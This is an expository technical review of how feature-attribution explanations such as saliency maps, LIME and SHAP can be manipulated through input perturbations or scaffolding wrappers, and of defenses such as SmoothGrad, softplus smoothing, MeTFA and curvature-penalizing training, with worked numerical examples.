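# Defenses that make attribution explanations robust to manipulation

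## What attribution explanations are and how they are manipulated

An attribution explanation, or attribution for short, is a list of scores for a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each score belongs to one feature of the input (a pixel in an image, a word in a text, a column in a table) and measures how much that feature contributed to the output. For images, software usually displays the scores as a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest pixels have the highest scores. People use attributions to check models they cannot otherwise inspect, for example to see whether a tumour classifier depends on the tumour or whether a credit model depends on race. Such checks are of little use if someone can change the scores at will. Since 2017, researchers have shown that this is possible for most of the common attribution methods and have proposed various defenses.

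Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by computing 10, plus 2 times income (in tens of thousands), minus 3 times the number of missed payments, plus 1 for each year in the present job. An applicant with an income of 4, two missed payments and five years in the job scores 17. The average applicant, with an income of 3, one missed payment and the same five years, scores 18. The applicant's higher income contributes +2 to the difference, the extra missed payment contributes −3, and the years in the job contribute 0. The attribution is therefore (2, −3, 0), which sums to −1, the difference between the two scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive this rule (weight times difference from the average) for any linear model with independent features in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

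Even here, the attributions depend on what the applicant is compared with. If the comparison is a row of zeros instead of the average applicant, the same model yields 8, −6 and 5. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the mathematics of these methods and conclude that all of them rely on such assumptions. So two attributions of one prediction can differ even when neither has been manipulated, which makes a manipulated one harder to recognise.

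### Methods that use the gradient

The weights of a deep network do not correspond one to one with its input features. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, get round this by treating the network as approximately linear in the neighbourhood of one image. The derivative of the class score with respect to a pixel then plays the part of that pixel's weight. The input gradient, as a saliency map, is the size of that derivative:

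$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $x_i$ is the $i$-th pixel. A single backward pass gives all the values, so the method needs very little compute.

The gradient's weakness is that it describes the model's behavior only very close to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-feature example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, the activation function of many networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole output.

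Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (often a black image) to the actual input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature correctly receives a score of 1. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

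Grad-CAM works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map $A^k$ by its average gradient, add the maps up, and keep only the areas that raise the class score $y^c$:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

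$Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. For two standard networks of the time, the grid was 14 by 14, so Grad-CAM highlights regions rather than individual pixels.

### Methods that query the model

LIME and KernelSHAP need no gradients. They submit many altered inputs to the model, record the outputs, and fit a simple linear model to the results. Anyone who can obtain predictions can use them, which makes them attractive to outside auditors.

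Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys out a random selection of them, many times over. For a text it deletes words. It runs the model on every altered copy and then looks for the linear model $g$ that best reproduces the outputs, with more weight on copies close to the original:

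$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

In this formula $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros recording which pieces remain in it, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps the list of features short. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME gives positive scores to sneezing and headache and a negative score to the absence of fatigue. One of their timing figures, for a large random forest, is based on 5,000 altered inputs per explanation, none of which needs to be a case that ever occurred.

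Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Applied to a model, the Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the output when that feature joins the others, over every order in which the features could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness, but they can disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output to $x_1$, while Shapley values assign half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who make this comparison, consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

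The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, estimates the values with a regression much like LIME's. It drops the penalty and replaces the closeness weight with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. With four features, a query that keeps one or three of them has weight 0.25 and a query that keeps two has weight 0.125. Nearly empty and nearly full selections count for more because they come closest to isolating a single feature.

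A model needs a number in every column, so even features treated as absent must be given values. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known features, but to make the calculation feasible they allow the features to be treated as independent. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) describes how KernelSHAP can then fill in the missing values from a randomly chosen row of the data. A query that keeps an applicant's age of 22 may take the years of employment from another row and produce a 22-year-old with thirty years of work. Sarpong and Commey note that this method agrees with the expected-output definition only when the features are independent, which the columns of a credit file are not.

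LIME and KernelSHAP thus explain a model largely from its behaviour on synthetic inputs. Many of these inputs lie off the data manifold, the region of input space that contains realistic data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that Shapley-style combinations unlike anything in the training data could distort the resulting scores. A dishonest model owner can distort the scores deliberately, because synthetic inputs are often recognisable.

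### Changing the input and changing the model

In input manipulation, someone makes a small change to the input that alters the attribution while the prediction stays the same or nearly so. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, express the condition compactly. For a model $f$, an explanation method $g$, an input $x$ and its altered copy $x'$:

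$$f(x)\approx f(x') \quad\text{but}\quad g(f,x)\neq g(f,x')$$

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) first showed that attribution explanations can be manipulated. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images too slightly for a viewer to notice. The classifier's predicted label stayed the same, but the saliency map moved to quite different parts of the picture. This worked on all three attribution methods they tested: the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value. Dombrowski and colleagues later steered the map towards a target chosen in advance. The usual explanation is that a deep network's gradient can change sharply between nearby inputs, and so can any attribution built on it.

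Ghorbani and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinical example. A model classifies a pathology image as malignant, and a doctor uses the saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy. A second image, indistinguishable from the first, is also classified as malignant, but its map highlights different tissue. An accuracy test would not detect this change because both diagnoses are correct. The change does not have to be malicious, since a bias in the measuring equipment could have a similar effect.

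Attributions should be stable, meaning that similar inputs should receive similar attributions. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) treat stability as a requirement for any explanation method, but add that the attribution should change when an attack alters the decision. The second condition matters because a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but useless. Stability also differs from faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model computes. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes that a trained network's saliency map can be very stable and still highlight a misleading region.

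In model manipulation, the model's owner, or someone else with control over it, leaves the inputs unchanged and builds or alters the model so that its attributions mislead while its ordinary predictions stay as intended. One way is to adjust the network's weights. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, notes that small, well-chosen adjustments can change the explanations with little effect on the predictions, and that an owner could use them to conceal bias.

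Scaffolding, introduced by Slack and colleagues in 2020, manipulates a model to mislead LIME and SHAP. A wrapper around the real model gives harmless answers to inputs that look like explainer queries and the real model's answers to everything else. If the real model discriminates by race, for example, applicants still receive biased decisions, but the attributions suggest that the model ignores race. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes the attack and proposes a defense.

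Carmichael and Scheirer set this attack in an audit. A company uses a model to make decisions about customers or patients, and outsiders can only query it. An auditor who does not know the model's type uses an explainer to check whether the decisions depend on a forbidden feature. Someone inside the company wants the check to fail and does not know which explainer the auditor will use or when the audit will happen, but can exploit a weakness that the common query-based explainers share.

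The two threats differ mainly in who can be trusted. A hospital worried about input manipulation controls its own network and wants accurate saliency maps, so it can retrain the network or change how it computes the maps. An auditor worried about scaffolding can do neither, because the network belongs to the party being audited. A defense against one threat therefore may not help against the other. A network whose gradients barely move under small changes to a photograph can still be placed inside a deceptive wrapper, and restricting KernelSHAP to realistic queries does not stabilize the hospital's saliency maps.

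Besides these two threats, Baniecki and Biecek list data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data used to train or explain a model, and backdoors, where a hidden trigger in the input switches the explanation. In 2023 they found no defense that clearly addressed the backdoor attacks they surveyed or several of the poisoning attacks. Attacks have since extended to models that combine images and text, which *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) studies.

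### Measuring how far an attribution has moved

To test a defense against input manipulation, researchers compute the attribution of an input before and after an attack and measure how similar the two are. Suppose an attack on a five-feature credit model has this effect:

| Feature | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Missed payments | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Debt | 0.20 | 0.20 |
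| Age | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Postcode | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scored features that the two attributions have in common. For k = 2, the top features are income and missed payments before the attack, and age and income after it. Only income appears in both, so the intersection is 50%. For k = 3, income and debt appear in both, so it is 67%. For k = 1, the top features differ, so it is zero. Because the value depends on k, a reported intersection means little unless k is also given.

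Rank correlation takes the whole ordering into account. Kendall's version, usually written τ, considers every pair of features and compares the pairs that keep their order with the pairs that reverse it. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, write it, for attributions $a$ and $b$ over $d$ features, as

$$\tau = \frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}(a_i-a_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(b_i-b_j)$$

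Kendall's τ runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for opposite ones. The five features in the credit example form ten pairs, of which five keep their order and five reverse it, so τ is 0. Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of scores follow a straight-line relationship, and here it is 0.18. Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, and here it is 0.

Cosine similarity treats each attribution as an arrow in a space with one dimension per feature and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

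$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity for the credit example is still high, at 0.79, even though the attack replaced the most important feature and scrambled the rest. This is because all ten scores are positive, so the vectors were bound to point in roughly the same direction. Pearson correlation subtracts the average from each list before making the same calculation, which removes most of the apparent agreement.

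Cosine similarity still has a practical advantage over Kendall's τ, which training cannot optimise directly because it is not differentiable. Wang and Kong prove that, under certain assumptions, a higher cosine similarity goes with a higher expected τ, and they use cosine similarity as a substitute in training.

In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) attacked the attribution of one flower photograph, which every model in the comparison still classified correctly. For a network with standard training, the top-1000 intersection fell to 0.1% and Kendall's τ to 0.26. For a network they had trained to keep its attributions stable, the figures were 58.8% and 0.67. The undefended network's τ stayed well above zero even though almost none of its thousand most important pixels stayed in the top thousand, presumably because many unimportant pixels kept their relative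 order. Researchers disagree about which measure best matches what a viewer would notice, and the choice can make a defense look better or worse.

All these numbers measure how stable attributions are when inputs are manipulated. They would not be relevant to scaffolding, where the attribution may be misleading from the start. The test for scaffolding is whether the explainer recovers the feature that the model's owner tried to hide.

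### Where a defense can act

Baniecki and Biecek match published defenses with the attacks each could address, and the matches largely follow the division between the two threats. Defenses that change a network's training or average several explanations mostly protect against small changes to the input. Defenses that change how LIME and SHAP choose their queries protect against scaffolding. Work by Wicker and colleagues is an exception, since it bounds how much an explanation can change under small changes to the input or to the network's weights. Those bounds still don't cover an owner who substitutes another model altogether.

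The drawbacks of a defense also depend on what it changes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that replacing a network's activation functions can degrade its performance, and that adding explicit penalties to the training objective does not scale easily. Changing the queries leaves the network unchanged but requires some knowledge of what realistic data look like.

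| Where the defense acts | What the defender does | Against input manipulation | Against model manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Trains the network so that its gradients or attributions move little when the input changes slightly | Yes; this is the main purpose | Little, because a dishonest owner can skip it; some guarantees cover small changes to the weights |
| The explanation method | Averages over noisy copies of the input or over several methods, or smooths the network only while explaining it | Yes | Limited; one wrapper can mislead several query-based methods at once |
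| The explainer's queries | Makes LIME or SHAP submit realistic inputs | Not designed for it | Yes, against scaffolding, because the queries no longer stand out |
| A separate detector | Compares the model's answers to explainer queries with its behaviour on real data | Not designed for it | Yes, against scaffolding |

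## Smoothing the explanation without retraining the model

The least disruptive defenses against input manipulation leave the network's weights and predictions unchanged and alter only how the defender computes the attribution map. They all rely on the fact that a gradient can't change much between two nearby inputs if the network has little curvature between them.

### Why curvature sets the limit

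Curvature is the speed at which a model's gradient changes as the input moves. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the class score with respect to the input, measures it. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use the Hessian to limit how far an attacker can move a gradient map. Let $h(x)=\nabla g(x)$ be the map for the class score $g$, and let $\gamma$ be a path from the original input $x$ to the altered input $x'$. The total change in the map is the sum of all the small changes along the way:

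$$h(x')-h(x)=\int_0^1 H(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)\,dt$$

A short step along the path changes the gradient by at most the length of the step times the norm (the overall size) of the Hessian at that point. If $H^*$ is the largest norm on the path and $L(\gamma)$ is the path's length, then

$$\|h(x')-h(x)\|\le H^*\,L(\gamma)$$

For example, if $H^*$ is 5 and the altered image is a straight-line distance of 0.1 from the original, the gradient can change by at most 0.5. The attacker chooses the path, within the limits of what a viewer would notice, so the defender can lower this bound only by reducing $H^*$.

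A year earlier, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, had proved a narrower version for inputs that receive exactly the same output. Such inputs form a surface in input space, and the gradient is perpendicular to it everywhere, so the gradient's direction turns only as fast as the surface bends. The limit on how much the map can change depends on the distance along the surface. On a heavily folded surface, this distance can be much longer than the straight line, so two nearly identical images can have very different maps. They restricted the result to equal outputs on purpose, since a limit covering all inputs would also restrict how much the map can change when the output changes.

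Neither bound is finite for a ReLU network. The network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. The Hessian is therefore zero within each piece and undefined at the borders.

### Replacing ReLU with softplus

The remedy in the 2019 paper is to round off the kinks, but only while computing the explanation. The deployed network still makes the predictions. A copy with the same weights, in which softplus replaces every ReLU, produces the map. Softplus is

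$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

As β grows, the bend gets sharper and closer to ReLU's. The slope, $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the second derivative peaks at β/4, at $z=0$.

Suppose a change to the image moves the input of one unit from −0.1 to 0.1. The unit passes its slope on to the gradient of the whole network, and the slope changes as follows:

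| Activation used for the map | Slope at −0.1 | Slope at 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.05 |

The path bound limits the change to β/4 times the distance. For a distance of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 when β = 10 and 0.05 when β = 1. The actual changes come close to both limits.

Dombrowski and colleagues extended this in 2020 from one unit to a fully connected network. Their bound on the Hessian is β/4 times a quantity that depends only on the weights. Since the weights stay fixed here, halving β halves the bound. However, softplus reduces the bound in every direction, so in practice the method loses the 2019 theorem's distinction between directions in which the output changes and those in which it stays constant.

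Dombrowski and colleagues took VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier, and manipulated 100 images for each of six attribution methods. Each manipulated image kept its predicted class, but its map resembled that of an unrelated image. When they recomputed the maps with smaller and smaller values of β, the maps for all six methods lost their resemblance to the attacker's target and moved back towards the originals. A β of about 1 worked well.

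### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017 to clean up speckled saliency maps, gets a similar effect from noise. It adds random noise to the input $N$ times, computes the gradient for each copy, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The single ReLU unit shows why averaging over noisy copies resembles softplus. The slope for each copy is either 0 or 1, so the average slope is the share of copies that are positive. With a noise level of σ = 0.17, that share is 0.28 when the input is −0.1 and 0.72 when it is 0.1. Softplus with β = 10 gave slopes of 0.27 and 0.73. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods agree exactly for a one-layer network if the noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution, which is very close to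 a normal distribution with σ of about 1.74/β. They did not prove this for deeper networks, although the maps looked alike.

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, found a relation that holds at any depth. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average, so SmoothGrad is the ordinary gradient of a blurred model:

$$\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

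Smoothing blurs the model's output across the input space, using the same operation that photo editors use to soften a picture. If the output's magnitude never exceeds $F$, the blurred model's gradient changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ therefore cuts this limit to a quarter.

The theorem shows why noise helps, but its limit is too loose to guarantee anything for images of realistic size, so certificates based on noise need a different construction. Suppose the model outputs a class probability ($F=1$), the noise is 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker may change every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by up to 8 levels out of 255. The altered image can then be about 12 units from the original, and the theorem's limit on the change in the map is about 600. But the gradient of a probability smoothed with this much noise has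 length at most about 2, so any two maps differ by at most about 4.

Wang and colleagues also propose Uniform Gradient, which draws the copies evenly from within a fixed radius of the input instead of using normally distributed noise. They took the idea from a technique for smoothing 3D meshes, in which each point moves to the average of its neighbours. For the single unit, a radius of 0.5 gives slopes of 0.4 and 0.6.

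They attacked each kind of map directly. On ImageNet they used 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 classifier and 50 noisy copies per map, and allowed changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixel levels. They summarised each similarity measure by the area under its curve over that range. A map that never moved would score 3 on top-1000 intersection, 3 on Spearman's rank correlation and 0 on cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity). These are the figures for the targeted attack from the 2019 paper:

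| Map | Top-1000 intersection | Rank correlation | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.72 | 1.73 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.02 | 1.89 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.45 | 2.10 | 0.47 |
| Uniform Gradient | 1.50 | 2.14 | 0.41 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap compared with the plain gradient, but the overlap was still only half of what it could be. The results are less consistent for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, where SmoothGrad had a lower rank correlation than the plain gradient (1.70 against 1.82). Uniform Gradient had an almost perfect intersection of 2.95, compared with 0.85 for SmoothGrad, yet their cosine distances were nearly the same (0.54 and 0.59). It is hard to see how both comparisons could describe the same maps, so the 2.95 is probably weak evidence on its own.

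Averaging also protects against attacks designed for the plain gradient. These take much less computation than attacks on an averaged map, so an attacker may try one and hope that it transfers. On 200 ImageNet images, Wang and colleagues found that perturbations designed to change the plain gradient also changed Integrated Gradients, but had less effect on SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient.

Because the noise is random, using few noisy copies adds some instability. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) compares each input's explanation with those of ten random neighbours, for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, a variant of LIME. On all three datasets, the largest difference approached zero as the number of noisy copies grew, and SmoothGrad was more stable than C-LIME for any fixed number of copies. However, random neighbours are a much easier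 test than neighbours an attacker has searched for.

### Taking the median instead of the mean

An average is sensitive to extreme values, so one noisy copy that falls on a steep part of the model can dominate a pixel's score. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), which estimates the median of the scores. It works with any attribution method because it needs only the maps of the noisy copies.

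For each feature, MeTFA sorts the scores from the $N$ copies and averages those that fall inside a confidence interval for the median. The interval requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, because each score is equally likely to fall above or below the true median, and the number below it therefore follows the same probabilities as the number of heads in $N$ coin tosses. With the default of ten copies and 95% confidence, the published formula discards the lowest score and the two highest and averages the other seven. If the ten scores for a pixel are 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16, 0.17, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.95, MeTFA returns 0.15, whereas the plain mean is 0.23, higher than nine of the ten scores.

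A second version of the test marks pixels as significantly important. If a pixel's median score were at or below a chosen threshold, the chance of its score exceeding that threshold in nine or more of ten copies would be at most 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. For eight or more copies the chance is 5.5%, so at the usual 5% level the score must exceed the threshold in at least nine. Gan and colleagues test every pixel separately and don't correct for the number of tests, because that would require far more copies. The confidence level therefore applies to single pixels, and a map with 50,000 pixels will probably contain some false positives.

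When Gan and colleagues added random noise to the input, MeTFA roughly halved the variation in maps from RISE, a method that queries the model with randomly masked images. The gain over SmoothGrad was modest, with variation about 5% lower using ten noisy copies of the input and 10% lower using seventy.

They also checked whether the smoothed maps still pointed to pixels the model uses. They deleted the highest-scored pixels first and recorded how fast the class score fell, then inserted the same pixels into a blank image and recorded how fast it rose. On the combined measure, where higher is better, MeTFA lowered the score of RISE from 0.40 to 0.37 and that of ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, from 0.47 to 0.43, but raised that of IGOS from 0.24 to 0.28. When they repeated the test on noisy images, MeTFA improved all three scores. They suspect that the unsmoothed maps partly reflect fragile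 features the model uses only for that exact image.

### Attacks aimed at the smoothed map

An attacker who doesn't know about the smoothing alters the image to manipulate the unsmoothed map. An adaptive attacker, who designs the change against the smoothed map, is a harder test of the defense.

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues ran targeted attacks directly on softplus maps with β = 0.8 and on SmoothGrad maps with ten noisy copies. For most images, the manipulated map resembled the target much less than it did without smoothing, and the changes to the image were equally or slightly more visible. However, most attacks on softplus maps ran for 500 optimisation steps, compared with 1,500 for most attacks on ordinary maps. Unless the shorter attacks had already stopped improving, this difference makes the softplus maps look more robust than they are. The same group wrote in 2020 that averaged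 explanations are naturally more resilient but not completely safe.

Gan and colleagues compared both kinds of attacker on 100 ImageNet images. They measured the average distance between the attacker's target and the defender's final map, so a larger distance means a less successful attack. They tested three attribution methods: CAM, which like Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer; LRP, which passes the class score backwards through the network layer by layer; and MASK, which finds the important region by optimisation.

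| Situation | CAM | LRP | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.0934 | 0.0340 | 0.1453 |
| MeTFA, attacker unaware | 0.2785 | 0.0657 | 0.1667 |
| MeTFA, attacker aware | 0.1705 | 0.0635 | 0.1648 |

When the attacker knew about MeTFA, the attack on CAM regained more than half of the effectiveness it had lost to the defense. This knowledge made almost no difference for LRP and MASK, but MeTFA had given MASK little protection to begin with.

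This test favours the defender in two ways. First, it measures only the distance from the attacker's target, so a map could score well without resembling the original. Such a map would still mislead a doctor. Second, the aware attacker knew all of MeTFA's settings but was also trying to make the undefended map match the target. An attacker who targeted only the defended map, which the doctor sees, might have done better. The test excluded methods such as LIME and RISE because the attacks need a gradient that these methods do not supply.

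All of these attacks are additive, meaning they add a small amount to each pixel value. An image can also change in other ways that a viewer would barely notice, such as slight warping. *On Smoothed Explanations* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) tested the smoothing methods against a wider range of attacks and found them robust mainly to additive ones. Attacks that combined additive and non-additive changes could still manipulate the smoothed maps.

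The path bound may explain this, because it measures distance by the change in pixel values, which is a poor guide to what people see. If a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, few viewers will notice, but the values along every edge change sharply. This makes the path long, so even a low-curvature network may have a very different gradient at its end. Smoothing is therefore a reasonable defense when the attacker can only add faint noise, but a weak one when the attacker controls the whole image.

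### What smoothing costs to run

A softplus map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same as a plain gradient. This is its main practical advantage over SmoothGrad, which needs both passes for every noisy copy of the input. Dombrowski and colleagues give 10 to 50 copies as typical, and Wang and colleagues used 50.

Smoothing multiplies the computation that the underlying attribution method already requires. Integrated Gradients with 30 steps, averaged over ten noisy copies, takes 300 gradient computations. MeTFA reruns the whole attribution method for each copy, so with LIME at 1,000 queries per explanation, the default of ten copies requires 10,000 queries. The copies are independent, so a defender with enough hardware can process them all at once. MeTFA can use fewer than ten copies, but its significance test requires at least five at the 5% level, and with five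 it marks too few pixels to be useful.

An attacker who targets a SmoothGrad map also has to compute that map at every step of the attack. With 50 copies, each step takes about 50 times as much computation as a step against the plain gradient.

### Whether the map still explains the deployed model

The main objection to these methods is that they explain a different function from the deployed model. Wang and colleagues' equation shows that a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. The softplus copy also differs from the original. For an input of −0.1, a ReLU unit outputs 0 and has a slope of 0, so a small change to the image has no effect through that unit. With β = 1, softplus outputs 0.64 and has a slope of 0.475, so the map attributes importance to pixels that act only through an inactive unit. In a deep network, these differences add up over many layers.

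Defenders reply that the smoothed map can be more informative about the original network than the exact gradient is. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on the full ImageNet validation set. They set pixels to zero in each map's order of importance and measured the network's accuracy. Accuracy fell faster with the softplus ranking than with the plain gradient's, and about as fast as with SmoothGrad's, so the smoothed maps were better at finding the pixels the classifier depended on.

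There is also a theoretical argument for smoothing. The exact gradient describes only infinitesimal changes, whereas people who read a saliency map usually want to know what would happen if a visible part of the image were different. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) looked for the attribution that best predicts how the output responds to larger changes, and arrived at a combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. On this view, some smoothing brings the map closer to what the user wants to know.

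The reply justifies moderate smoothing, but not unlimited smoothing. Yeh and colleagues also show that the explanation least sensitive to the input is a constant, which is useless. In the softplus experiments, as β became small, the gradient maps started to resemble those of guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Wang and colleagues left guided backpropagation out of their tests because its maps may not depend on the model at all. A defender who keeps lowering β may therefore get a stable map that increasingly reflects the image rather than the network. The pixel-deletion test can help find where this begins, although it relies on the network's behaviour on images with deleted pixels, which are unrealistic.

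Deploying the smoothed function removes the objection, because SmoothGrad then explains the model in use. Randomized smoothing does this by basing each prediction on many noisy copies of the input. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses this connection to compute maps for a smoothed ResNet-50, with the same random noise for the prediction and the explanation. The drawback is that every prediction, as well as every explanation, requires many passes through the network.

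## Training networks with lower curvature

A defender can also train the network itself to have low curvature. The attribution map then comes from the same network that makes the predictions, so it explains the deployed model, and each prediction still takes one forward pass. But the defender must control the training and may have to accept a less accurate network.

### How weights and activations limit the Hessian

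A defender who swaps in softplus only at explanation time leaves the weights fixed. Training can change them too, and the 2020 bound on the Hessian by Dombrowski and colleagues shows how much they matter. For a fully connected network with $L$ layers, the full bound is

$$\|H\|_F\le s_2\sum_{m=1}^{L}s_1^{\,L+m-2}\,(w_1\cdots w_m)^2\,(w_{m+1}\cdots w_L)$$

Here $w_l$ is the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the weight matrix of layer $l$. When $m=L$, the last bracket is empty and counts as 1. The largest first and second derivatives of the activation function are $s_1$ and $s_2$, which equal 1 and β/4 for softplus.

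For a two-layer network with softplus activations, the limit on curvature is $\frac{\beta}{4}(w_1^2w_2+w_1^2w_2^2)$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the norms of the layers' weights. If both norms are 2 and β is 10, the limit is 2.5 × (8 + 16) = 60. Halving β lowers it to 30, while halving both norms instead lowers it to 5.

Two remedies follow from the formula. The first is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, with a strength λ that the defender chooses. The second is training with softplus instead of ReLU, which keeps $s_2$ small. Dombrowski and colleagues' third remedy adds the size of the Hessian to the training loss as a penalty, without using the formula.

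The formula gives the direction of the effect, but its bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee. One of the paper's six-layer image classifiers had an average weight norm of 11 and a measured Hessian norm of about 92. For a fully connected network with six layers of that norm, the formula's upper bound on the Hessian norm would be more than a trillion.

In principle, training could also undo the benefit of softplus by rescaling the weights. A unit with β = 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 10 if its incoming weights are ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this did not happen in their networks, where weight norms were about the same regardless of β.

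Weight decay also helps ReLU networks, although the formula gives an infinite value for them. The product of the layers' weight norms limits how much the gradient jumps at each kink. The gradient's total change also depends on the number of kinks on the path from the original input to the altered one, which weight decay does not directly control.

### Estimating the Hessian with one random vector

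The exact Hessian of a CIFAR-10 classifier takes one backward pass for each of the image's 3,072 values, far too many to repeat throughout training. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate its norm instead. They draw a vector $v$ of independent standard normal numbers and multiply it with the gradient, which gives a single number. A second backward pass, through that number, gives $Hv$. The squared length of $Hv$ is correct on average:

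$$\|H\|_F^2=\mathbb E_v\Big[\big\|\nabla_x\big(v^\top\nabla_x g(x)\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

This works because the products of different entries of $v$ average to zero, while the square of each entry averages to one. For example, the Hessian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) has a squared norm of 4 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 15. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (3, 4), with a squared length of 25, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −2), with a squared length of 5. The average is 15. A single vector gives a poor estimate in two dimensions, but one vector per image was enough for their image classifier, because the error was only about 6% and averaging over a batch reduces it further.

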